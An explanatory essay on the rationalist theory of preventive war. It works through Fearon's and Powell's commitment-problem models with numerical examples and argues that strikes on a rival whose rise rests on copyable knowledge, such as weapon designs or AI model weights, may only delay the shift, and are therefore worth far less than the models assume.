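# Can preventive war halt a power shift driven by knowledge that can be copied?

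## Power shifts, preventive war and knowledge that can be copied

A preventive war is an attack that a state makes now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. The term covers a single air raid as well as a full invasion. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 on this reasoning, and American leaders relied heavily on fear of an Iraqi bomb when they argued for invading Iraq in 2003. In *Preventive War*, a survey of the concept, Levy sums up the logic as "better now than later", meaning that a state should fight while it still has a chance to weaken its rival, because waiting means a weaker bargaining position, rising demands from the rival and perhaps a worse war.

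Suppose one state has the stronger army today, but its rival is about three years from having a weapon that will reverse that. The stronger state (the declining state, since its relative power is about to fall) knows where the rival's two weapons plants are and can destroy both this month, but doing so would take lives, cost money and provoke retaliation. It also knows that the weapon's designs are on servers it has not found, that an ally of the rival may hold another set, and that several hundred engineers have learned to work from them. Its bombs can reach only the plants. The declining state has to judge what the attack would achieve and whether that would justify the deaths, expense and retaliation.

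### Preventive and preemptive war

People often confuse preventive war with preemptive war. A state preempts when it believes it will be attacked within days or hours and wants the advantage of striking first, though it would usually rather have no war at all. A state that fights a preventive war faces no imminent attack, but chooses to fight now because it expects worse conditions in the long term. *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, a Carnegie Council interview, describes the preventive motive as "fear of the future", a worry about where a growing rival will stand in two or five years.

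Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the article on which most later theory builds, illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to stop them, either man could be killed if he trusts the other. The danger comes from the advantage of surprise and would exist even if neither man were getting stronger. Fearon doubts that this pure form of preemption has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack, whatever settlement was reached.

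Preventive motives look more common. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That is probably too strong. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient, so he prefers to call prevention a motive or a strategy rather than a type of war. Germany in 1914 shows why the label is hard to apply. German leaders feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a two-front war against Russia and France, which is a preventive motive, yet they insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed.

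### Why war is a puzzle, and what a commitment problem is

Fearon argues that a state's expectation of gaining more than it loses explains very little about why it attacks. War kills soldiers, destroys cities and uses up money, so both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of the stakes the war produces. To explain a war, we therefore have to explain what stopped them from agreeing.

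Suppose two states dispute an oilfield that will earn 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all, and that they value each year's earnings equally. Each has an even chance of winning the whole field in a war, and a war would cost each of them 50. Each can then expect an average of 450 from fighting, which is 500 minus the cost of 50. Any split that gives each state at least 450, such as an even split of 500 each, is at least as good as war for both.

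Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states with such deals available might still fight. One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff, so they may misjudge which deals the other would take. The other reason is a commitment problem: a deal exists that both prefer to war, but at least one side will have an incentive to break it later and nobody can hold that side to its word. (Fearon also considers stakes that cannot be divided, and Powell (2006) argues that these are really commitment problems too.)

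Preventive war belongs to the second kind. Suppose that in the oilfield example, the rival's chance of winning a war rises from one half to nine in ten after the first year and stays there. The rival can then expect 760 from fighting over the remaining nine years, which is nine-tenths of 900 less the cost of 50. It will accept no deal worth less than that, so at most 140 is left for the declining state. Even if the rival also hands over the entire first year's income, the declining state gets at most 240. It can expect 450 from fighting at once, so it fights, although both sides would have done better by splitting the field evenly for all ten years. The rival would gladly promise that split today, but by the second year it would have no reason to keep the promise.

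The power shift has to be large for this to happen. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell writes that bargaining breaks down when the shift is bigger than the surplus that peace would save. In the example, what the rival can expect from war rises by 310, while peace saves only the 100 that the two sides would have spent on fighting. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, but acknowledges that readers may find shifts this large suspect. States can often offset part of a rival's growth by arming themselves.

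In this argument, a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought that an Iraq in control of Gulf oil would invade the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that depended on oil. The incentive to break the deal comes from the change in power, and it would tempt almost any government in the same position, even if neither side was unusually greedy or mistaken about the other's intentions.

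In principle, a rising state may be able to avoid being attacked by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon reads this logic into the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well. This works with territory because everyone can see that a state that gives up a province no longer has it, but a state can keep a copy of a weapon design it hands over.

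All the oilfield arithmetic also depends on a single war settling who owns the field for all ten years. If the loser can come back in the fourth year with the same new weapon, the value of 450 for fighting at once is wrong.

### Rises that states choose to build

Power shifts can come from slow growth in population or industry, or from a particular programme. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Kocher's essay for general readers, summarises the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that shifts fast and large enough to threaten war nearly always come from such programmes. Japan and West Germany grew quickly relative to the United States in the 1980s without alarming Washington, because neither chose to use its wealth to build a great army or a nuclear arsenal. Iran was not gaining on the United States economically, yet a decision to build a bomb would have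 changed the relationship between them.

Debs and Monteiro argue that preventive wars need uncertainty about what the other side is building. Military programmes take years to pay off, so a stronger state that sees one from the start can threaten to strike before the weapons are ready. If the other government believes the threat, it will not start the programme. On their account, a fully visible programme of this kind never leads to war. Their main case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, since the programme that the Bush administration feared did not exist. Their conclusion qualifies Fearon's argument, which needs no uncertainty. If they are right, a rising state also has a reason to hide what it is doing, and designs are much easier to hide than plants.

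A programme also gives an attacker a target, which slow economic growth does not. But a programme consists of buildings, machines, materials, people and information, and an attack does not damage them all in the same way.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is knowledge recorded in documents, designs, code or files, which anyone with access can copy exactly. Tacit knowledge is the skill of people and teams that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes the distinction from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who call codified knowledge "explicit" and define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "cannot effectively be stored or transferred by entirely impersonal means".

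Carrigan's best example comes from Iran's early work on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their machines became unbalanced and disintegrated. They eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks to trial and error. The case is small, but it shows how knowledge gained through trial and error can become easy to copy. Once somebody has worked out that assemblers need gloves, others can be given that instruction in writing.

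Dennis gives two larger examples in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Soviet spies obtained plans of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own, slightly longer than the original American project took. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written, but their first two tests failed.

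Neither case cleanly isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in those four years, which would have taken time however skilled its scientists were. The Livermore designers were trying new materials and unfamiliar designs. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failure but is unlikely to stop it. Still, he says that an American laboratory needs about ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist as a weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty designers at that level even at the height of the Cold War.

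### Model weights, training methods and compute

Artificial intelligence divides along similar lines, with one addition. Developers train an AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights make up the trained model much as a text makes up a book. Running the model takes compute, meaning chips and the electricity to run them, and training it takes far more.

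RAND (2024), a report by the American research organisation on protecting model weights from theft, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the compute to run the model and a description of its structure, which they might be able to infer from the weights. Stolen weights are a finished product with no real nuclear equivalent, since someone who steals a bomb design must still carry out a long industrial project to build the bomb.

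Training methods are closer to the bomb design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes them as scattered across code, internal documents, conversations and researchers' heads, often all at once. Some are compact enough for one person to give away in a phone call. They are also valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance. A method can improve successive generations of models, but only for those with the compute, data and engineers to use it.

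Both of these reports are about theft, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to attack, since an asset that is hard to keep in one place is also hard to destroy by hitting one place. Compute is the exception, because chips cannot be copied digitally.

### What an attack can do to a rise

To rebuild a bombed factory, its owner has to find the money, machines and time all over again. But bombing a computer that holds a design destroys the design only if no other copy exists, and restoring it from a copy may take an afternoon. The attacker has to find every copy, and has no good way of confirming that it has found them all.

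A file that can be copied has not necessarily been copied. When RAND wrote, the weights of the most advanced models ran to terabytes, which made it easier to notice someone copying them out. A company worried about theft has good reason to keep few copies under close guard, while a government worried about bombing has reason to keep many copies in different places. The number and location of copies therefore have to be established case by case, unless the developer has published the weights. Once weights are published, RAND sees no value in securing particular copies, and destroying them would be just as ineffective.

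An attack on the plants in the plain case could therefore have three outcomes. It might stop the rise, so that the rival never gets the weapon, perhaps because it cannot replace something it has lost or because it gives up. It might only delay the rise, so that the rival gets the weapon later. Or it might leave the rise untouched, because the rival's growing strength did not depend on what the bombs hit. That would happen if the real work had moved to a third plant, or if the new strength came from a model already running on an ally's machines.

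A single raid can wreck a programme's plants, kill a few of its engineers and leave its designs untouched. The programme resumes only when the slowest missing part has been replaced, so a surviving blueprint saves no time if rebuilding the plants takes longer than redrawing the blueprint would have. The length of the delay also depends on how long the rival would have needed without the attack. If it was three years from its weapon and now needs five, the attack has delayed it by two years. Levy lists rebuilding time among the main things a government should weigh before such a strike, and adds that if rebuilding takes only a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

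## How the standard model makes war final

The oilfield example assumed that one war would decide who owned the field for all ten years. In the standard formal models of preventive war, a single war also settles the dispute permanently. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* builds on Fearon's 1995 article and gives a version simple enough to work through with numbers.

In every period, two states divide a stake worth 1, such as a year's income from disputed territory. Both value future payoffs less than present ones, by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away is worth δ² times as much. The endless series of stakes is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the series is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, and the total is 10.

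If the two states fight, the rising state wins with probability p and the declining state with probability 1 − p. The war destroys a fraction d of the stake, and the winner takes everything that remains. Both governments know these numbers, so a war in this model cannot result from a bluff or a misjudgement.

### Bargaining while power stays the same

Suppose that p is 0.3, d is 0.2 and there is only one period. The rising state can expect 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from a war, and the declining state 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. As with the oilfield, a deal saves what the war would have destroyed. The declining state can offer its rival 0.24 and keep 0.76, which is 0.2 more than it can expect from fighting. The gain is the same however strong the rival is. If the rival had a 0.9 chance of winning, it would demand 0.72, leaving the declining state 0.28, but the declining state could expect only 0.08 from fighting.

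Powell thinks this result leads to some strange readings of history. If only private information can cause war, a state that knows what its rival wants will always prefer conceding it to fighting. Yet Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Powell therefore looks for reasons to fight that would remain even if both sides had complete information.

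If the odds of winning never change, repeating the bargain gives the declining state no reason to fight. It can offer 0.24 and keep 0.76 in every period, which is worth 7.6 at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, compared with 5.6 from a war.

### Adding the power shift

Now suppose the rising state's chance of winning increases from p to p + Δ after the first period and stays there. If Δ is 0.4, its chance rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

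If the declining state fights at once, it wins with probability 1 − p and then holds the surviving part of the stake in every period to come. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) = 0.7 × 0.8/0.1 = 5.6.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get in the first period is the whole stake, worth 1. The rising state would agree to take nothing for one period, since it can expect 5.04 from later periods and only 2.4 from fighting now. From the second period on, the rising state could get (p + Δ)(1 − d) = 0.56 per period by going to war, so the declining state must offer at least that much and can keep at most 0.44. Those later payoffs are worth 0.9 × 0.44/0.1 = 3.96 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.96 to the declining state, less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

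| | First period | All later periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 0.56 | 5.04 | 5.60 |
| Wait, on the best terms available | 1.00 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| Gain from fighting | −0.44 | +1.08 | +0.64 |

As with the oilfield, both sides would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to war, but the rising state would break the agreement once it could get 0.56 per period by fighting.

For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the comparison between fighting and waiting reduces to a short condition. The declining state fights if

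Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state would lose to the power shift in each later period, and the right side is what war destroys in each period. In the example these are 0.32 and 0.2. The starting odds, p, have dropped out, so a very patient state's decision depends on how much stronger its rival will get, whatever the balance is today. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to provoke an attack, and if war destroys half of it, no shift is large enough.

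A less patient state may prefer to take the whole stake for one period and accept worse terms afterwards. With the example's other numbers, the state fights only if δ is above 0.44/0.56, or about 0.79. At a δ of 0.7, fighting is worth 1.87 and waiting 2.03. Patience usually makes cooperation easier in repeated games, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient state cares more about bad terms later.

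Powell writes the condition in a more general form, which he calls the inefficiency condition. Call the amount that each side can secure for itself by using force its lock-in value. Bargaining fails if the rising side's lock-in value, discounted by one period, is going to grow by more than the surplus from peace, meaning the value of the whole stream of stakes minus what the two sides can lock in today. In symbols, with R for the rising side, D for the declining side and B for the value of the whole stream,

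δM_R(next period) − M_R(now) > B − [M_R(now) + M_D(now)].

In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2. The difference is 0.64, as in the table.

Powell also fits preemption into this scheme. A state that negotiates when it could have attacked gives its opponent the advantage of striking first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by f and being attacked first lowers it by f, patient states cannot keep the peace when 2f(1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the fraction of the disputed benefits that war destroys.

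### Where finality enters

In Powell's model, war is a costly lottery that eliminates one of the two states and ends the game. Because war is final, the model can divide the payoff from fighting by 1 − δ, which applies the result of one war to every period that follows.

Treating war as final involves two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The winner keeps the stake for good, and the rising state's better odds, p + Δ, never apply once a war has started. Powell does not have to explain how the fighting halts the rise, because no rival remains to rise after the declining state wins.

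Almost all of the value of war in the example comes from these assumptions. Of the 5.6 that the declining state expects from fighting, 5.04 arrives after the first period. The state fights because war leaves it 0.44 worse off than peace in the first period but 1.08 better off afterward. That later gain would have to be recalculated if the war only postponed the power shift.

Fearon relies on a similar finality in his example of the two gunslingers. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon argues that this cannot work for the gunslingers, however long they expect to live near each other, because a man who trusts the other and is killed cannot retaliate.

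Powell also describes a route to war that does not require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending a large share of its resources every year. It may then prefer to try once to eliminate the rival and, if it succeeds, spend the money on something else. President Eisenhower seems to have considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In the Harvard dissertation *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) explains the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the costs of arming in peacetime. This reasoning also requires war to have a lasting result, because a state that must keep guarding against a defeated rival does not save the cost of deterrence.

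### A nuclear programme that war ends for good

In Powell's model, power shifts on a known date, whatever anyone does. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a shift that the rising state can bring about only by investing in a nuclear weapons programme. The declining state already has nuclear weapons and sees only part of what its rival is doing.

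Coe's dissertation includes an earlier version of the model, in a chapter written with Bas. The rival has to solve two technical problems, such as enriching uranium and building a working device. Each attempt succeeds or fails partly by luck, so neither side knows when the weapon will be ready. The declining state sometimes learns how far the programme has come and sometimes learns nothing. The winner of a war receives the whole stake in that period and in every later one, and the loser gets nothing. The model also subtracts an amount from each side's payoff in every later period, whoever wins.

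Suppose the declining state knows that its rival is one step away from getting a new weapon and will complete that step this period with probability λ. Suppose also that the weapon would cut the declining state's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.3, that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, and that δ is again 0.9. If the rival gets the weapon, it will demand better terms, leaving the declining state worse off than if it had fought by 0.2 per period, or 1.8 over all later periods. But by fighting now, the declining state gives up 0.4 this period, because it could have had the whole stake and a war is worth only 0.6. It attacks if λ × 1.8 is greater than 0.4, so the rival's chance of success this period must be above about 22%. Bas and Coe prove the general condition in an online appendix.

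The declining state may also attack without firm evidence, because its suspicion grows over time. If the rival has a 20% chance of clearing each hurdle in any period, the estimated chance that it has cleared the first one rises from zero to one half after five periods without news or a nuclear test. Some of the resulting wars are mistakes, because the programme was further from success than the attacker feared. In other runs of the model, the rival acquires the weapon by surprise and there is no war.

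This is a much richer account of how a state decides when to attack, but the attack itself is the same as in Powell's model. Coe and Bas explicitly leave out limited preventive strikes and other measures that would not end the game. Their model therefore fits the 2003 invasion of Iraq much better than Israel's raids of 1981 and 2007, after which both sides could still act. The 1.8 in the example is the value of making sure the rival never gets the weapon. A raid that set the programme back three periods would be worth less, and presumably would also cost less.

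Bas and Coe (2012) use the same kind of war in *Arms Diffusion and War*, which models how new weapons spread between states. They assume that once one state has a weapon, its rival is at least as likely as before to get it, and may be more likely because it now knows the weapon can be built and may be able to steal the method. The model is relevant to a rise based on knowledge because it lets knowledge cross borders. However, this happens only in peacetime, since a war ends the game and what each state knows no longer affects the outcome.

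They illustrate the model with three cases, and the assumption fits some better than others. It fits the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand fairly well, because Maori tribes that had just acquired firearms tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. It fits the Six-Day War of 1967 poorly. They link that war to Egyptian fears about Israel's nuclear programme, but it eliminated neither state, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973.

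### Why modellers end the game with war

The standard models treat war as final partly because of where they come from. Bas and Coe trace theirs to work by economists in the 1980s on how two people bargain over dividing something when either can walk away and take an outside option. A seller, for example, might end the negotiation by selling to somebody else. Theorists of war replaced walking away with fighting.

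Modellers also treat war as final because it is simpler. If war ends the game, they can write its value in a single formula and concentrate on the bargaining. If both sides survive, they will bargain again and perhaps fight again, so the value of the first war depends on everything that could follow it. Bas and Coe give simplicity as their reason for leaving out limited attacks. In a footnote, they say that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive than a full war, but might have to be repeated and might be more or less likely to work. They add that states would choose between the two by comparing cost and effectiveness, and would resort to either for the same underlying reasons.

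This defence seems right for the question Fearon and Powell set out to answer, which was why states that know everything about each other would ever fight. One clear case is enough to answer that, and a war that settles everything provides one. The defence works less well for a government deciding whether a particular attack is worth making. That government mostly has to estimate the cost and effectiveness that Bas and Coe set aside, and a model that assumes complete success will make the attack look better than it is.

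### Wars that end without eliminating anyone

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory explains how wars start but not how they stop. Following the historian Geoffrey Blainey, they hold that an account of why a war began should also explain why it ended, since the fighting must have removed whatever caused it. If private information caused the war, the explanation is easy, because the two sides learn about each other by fighting. If a commitment problem caused it, the theory can explain the war's end only by having one side destroy the other. And if states can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem could have caused the war.

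By one count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 (64%) ended short of total military victory for one side. In those wars, both sides agreed to stop while they could still fight. A model in which war eliminates the loser therefore describes most wars poorly. The figure supports no more than that, because it covers wars of every kind, most of which may have had nothing to do with a power shift, and because a negotiated settlement can still change the balance between two countries for decades.

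Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles to show that fighting can remove a commitment problem without eliminating a state. The two sides can negotiate before each battle. Every battle uses up some of each side's resources and carries some risk that one side will collapse, in which case the other takes everything that is left. The two sides share that risk if both choose to fight, but if one attacks while the other is keeping the peace, the victim bears all of it. This advantage of surprise causes the power shift, since a state that holds back gives its opponent the chance to attack first.

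In one worked example, two sides with resources of 30 each dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle takes 1 from each side's resources and has an 18% chance of ending in a collapse. The sides fight twelve battles and then make peace if neither has collapsed. By then the combined value of the resources and the prize has fallen from 72 to 48, and each side leaves with 24. Either side could have kept 30 by giving up the prize at the start, if it could have relied on the other to stop there.

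Peace becomes possible after the twelfth battle because a surprise attack is no longer worth the risk. Before that battle, both sides know they will settle straight afterwards, so an attacker risks only one battle. After it, the next chance to settle is seven battles away, and there is less left to seize. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that war reduces the temptation that caused it, and that this takes so long here because neither side can credibly threaten to fight to the end when both know a settlement is coming.

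This answers the objection, since it shows that fighting can end a commitment problem while both sides survive. But in the example, each battle has an 18% chance of a collapse, so the chance of getting through all twelve without one is 0.82¹², or about 9%. The war therefore ends with one side's collapse about nine times in ten, the outcome the model was meant to make unnecessary.

It also does not carry over easily to a rival that is growing stronger. Leventoğlu and Slantchev believe that their results have broader implications, because Powell showed that surprise attacks and long-term growth create the same kind of commitment problem. But in their model the temptation to attack fades because both sides are running out of resources, and neither ever rebuilds. A state with a new weapon design could lose much of its wealth in a war and still have the design when its economy recovered. The model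 also makes peace final, since the game ends once both sides hold back from attacking in the same period, and they keep what they have. It therefore replaces Powell's assumption that war is final with the assumption that the destruction war causes and the settlement that follows are permanent.

### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students at a university in Nanjing play a version of the standard model for money. Each game has two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. One student, as the rising power, offers a split, and the other, as the declining power, accepts it or fights. Only the declining player can start a war, so nobody fights out of fear of being attacked. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30%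 chance in the second.

Fighting in the first stage therefore earns the declining player an average of 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens. The rising player can offer at most 10 in that stage and has no reason to offer anything in the next, so a declining player who cares only about average winnings should always fight. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Share of games with a first-stage war |
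|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance cut to 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each game | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players meet in all 20 rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 71.8% |

As the theory predicts, a smaller power shift, a binding promise and a higher cost of fighting each led to fewer wars. But the theory also predicts war either always or never, and the students' behavior was far from that. Letting them talk prevented more wars than letting the rising player make a binding promise, although the theory predicts that talk makes no difference.

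The baseline choice is close, which probably explains some of this. A declining player offered all 10 tokens can take them for certain or gamble on winning 15 or losing 5. Many people would take the 10, even though the gamble is worth slightly more on average. Getting 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second also gives each player half the total, which may have seemed fair. When fighting cost only 1 token, the gamble was worth 15 on average, and 65% of the declining players offered all 10 tokens still fought.

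The binding promise might have worked better if the rising players had offered enough tokens. They needed to offer at least 11 over the two stages, but in 42% of games they offered less. War followed about 60% of those low offers, compared with 32% of sufficient offers. Non-binding promises had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought, which suggests that the students understood the commitment problem quite well.

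Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011), who varied the discount factor and found more preventive wars when players had more reason to care about the future. That matches the effect of δ in Powell's model.

The offers and war rates in the Nanjing experiment can't show whether war settles anything, because Abbink and colleagues built the lock-in assumption into the rules. A player who won in the first stage collected the tokens for both stages, and the second stage, in which the rising player would have been stronger, never took place. If a first-stage win had secured only that stage's 10 tokens, and the players had then gone on to the second stage at the new odds, fighting in the first stage would have been worth 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 tokens to the declining player, who could have expected nothing more from the second stage. That player would have done better to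 accept any opening offer above 3 tokens.

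## When war only postpones the shift

Most raids leave both governments in place, and the rival can start again. To work out the value of such an attack, we can keep Powell's two states, the stake of 1 per period and the numbers in the example, and change only the attack's effects. The attack now eliminates neither state. The declining state takes a one-time loss of K, and the power shift is postponed by T periods, after which the rival becomes as strong as it would have been without the attack.

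This is an illustration built on Powell's set-up, not a published theorem, and it leaves out a good deal. It assumes that the declining state attacks at most once, that both sides know T in advance, and that K covers everything the declining state loses by attacking, including through retaliation. The peacetime shares come from Powell's formula, in which the declining state gives its rival exactly what the rival could expect from an all-out war. But the declining state cannot choose an all-out war itself and can only launch the limited attack or wait. Israel was in roughly this position in 1981, when it could bomb an Iraqi reactor but had no prospect of conquering Iraq.

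### What a delay is worth

The declining state keeps 0.76 of the stake in each period before the shift and 0.44 in each period after it, so it loses 0.32 per period once its rival is stronger. Call this loss g. (In Powell's terms it is Δ(1 − d), or 0.4 × 0.8.) Without an attack, the losses begin in the second period. An attack that buys T periods of delay spares the declining state the first T of those losses, and their value today is

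δg + δ²g + … + δ^T g = gδ(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ).

The attack pays if this is more than K.

When δ is 0.9, a permanent stop is worth 0.32 × 0.9/0.1 = 2.88, which is the difference between keeping 0.76 in every period (worth 7.6) and keeping 0.76 once and 0.44 from then on (worth 4.72). A five-period delay is worth 1.18 and a two-period delay 0.55. A government that mistook a five-period delay for a permanent stop would overvalue its attack by a factor of about 2.4.

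The break-even delay is the shortest delay that makes the attack worth its cost. If K is 1.5, equal to the whole disputed income for a period and a half, the break-even delay is seven periods, which just covers the cost. The break-even delay grows faster than the cost. An attack that costs 0.5 needs a delay of two periods, one that costs 1 needs five, one that costs 2 needs twelve and one that costs 2.5 needs twenty. If the attack costs 2.88 or more, no delay is long enough. This is because each extra period of delay lies further in the future and so counts for less today. The first adds 0.29 to the value of the attack, and the twentieth adds only 0.04.

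### Why patience counts for less

The standard model finds that patient states are readier to fight, but this depends heavily on the assumption that war stops the shift permanently. We can see this by calculating what different delays are worth to states with different discount factors.

| Discount factor (δ) | Two-period delay | Five-period delay | Ten-period delay | Permanent stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
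| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.88 | 2.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.55 | 3.03 | 31.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 3.18 | 319.68 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 3.20 | No limit |

A permanent stop gains the state 0.32 in every period forever, so its value grows without limit as the state becomes more patient and δ approaches 1. A delay of T periods yields only T such gains, worth at most gT in total. For an impatient state with a δ of 0.7, a ten-period delay is worth nearly as much as a permanent stop. The lock-in assumption is therefore most misleading for patient states, which are the ones the standard model predicts will fight.

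With K at 1.5, a state would go to war for a permanent stop if its δ is above about 0.82, but for a five-period delay only if its δ is about 0.98 or more. No state, however patient, would go to war for a four-period delay, because that delay is worth at most 1.28.

Even this favours the attacker, because K is a one-off cost. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell points out that a one-off cost becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as δ approaches 1. He uses Fearon's model of territory that brings military strength, such as a mountain pass, to show that with one-off costs, patient states go to war over any sudden jump in power, however small. If fighting instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits in every period, they go to war only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when d is 0.2.

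The same change does more to weaken the case for a delay. Suppose that instead of K, the attack lowers the declining state's payoff by 0.02 in every period from now on, perhaps through lost trade or a permanently larger garrison. The total discounted loss is 0.2 for a state with a δ of 0.9 and 2 for a state with a δ of 0.99. A five-period delay is worth 1.18 to the first state and 1.55 to the second, so the first attacks. The second does not, because it is more patient and gives more weight to the losses that continue after the benefit of the delay has ended.

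### What the rising state can offer

In Powell's version of the example, the rising state could concede the entire first-period stake and still face a war, because the declining state would still be 0.64 better off fighting. Concessions can more easily prevent an attack that would only delay the power shift.

The rising state can add at most 0.24, its entire first-period share, to the declining state's income before the shift, because a promise to pay more later would not be credible. If it gives up all of that share, the attack has to be worth K + 0.24, or 1.74, to be better than waiting. The break-even delay then rises from seven periods to nine.

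An eight-period delay shows how such a deal would work. The delay is worth 1.64 to the declining state, 0.14 more than the attack costs, so the declining state would attack if its rival offered nothing. But the rival can prevent the attack by cutting its own first-period share from 0.24 to 0.10. It should prefer to do so, since the attack would cost it 1.64 in delayed income plus the damage. If the attack would stop the rise permanently, the declining state would gain 1.38 after costs, and no first-period concession could match that. Powell's condition for war, that the shift must be larger than the surplus from peace, is harder to meet when force can preserve the old terms for only a few periods.

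The deal requires the two sides to have similar estimates of the delay. The rival knows much better than the attacker where its copies and spare machines are. If the rival expects to rebuild in three periods and the attacker expects it to take eight, the rival may regard the threat as a bluff and offer nothing, and the attacker then goes ahead. The rival could try to correct the mistake by proving that its designs are safe elsewhere, but the proof might reveal to the attacker where to bomb next. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, describes Saddam Hussein facing a similar problem before 2003. Weapons inspectors could have shown how limited Iraq's programmes were, but Saddam feared that they would also record where his arms were and that Iraq's enemies would use the information.

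### When nobody knows how long the delay will be

No government knows the length of the delay, T, before it attacks. Using its average estimate will usually make the attack look better than it is, because the early periods of a delay are worth more than the later ones. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be two periods or twelve. The average is seven, and a delay of seven periods would be just long enough to cover a K of 1.5. But two periods are worth 0.55 and twelve are worth 2.07, so the attack is worth 1.31 on average, which is less than K, and the government should not attack.

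A raid on a nuclear programme can delay it by a random length of time. Bas and Coe treat war as final in their 2016 model of proliferation, but when they test the theory against history, they treat raids as setbacks. In their data, Iraq's programme starts again from the first stage after Israel's strike of 1981, and so does Iran's after Iraq's last successful strike on the Bushehr reactor in 1988. If a programme has a 20% chance of clearing its first hurdle in any period, sending it back to the start delays it by five periods on average, but sometimes by one and sometimes by fifteen. With the example's numbers, such a setback is worth 1.03, compared with 1.18 for a delay of exactly five periods.

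A government can lose more than this by simply misjudging how long the delay will last. If it expects ten periods, it values the delay at 1.88, more than the 1.5 it gives up by fighting. If the delay lasts only three periods, it is worth 0.78, and the government has a net loss of 0.72.

Errors of that size are plausible. According to an article published by E-International Relations, some estimates in the early 2010s, including certain Israeli ones, were that sustained air strikes could delay Iran's nuclear programme by as much as three to five years. Other people, including the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, thought one to two years more likely. If a period is a year and δ is 0.9, the attack is worth between 0.78 and 1.18 on the longer estimate, and between 0.29 and 0.55 on the shorter one. A government that expected to lose 0.7 by attacking would attack on the first estimate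 but not on the second.

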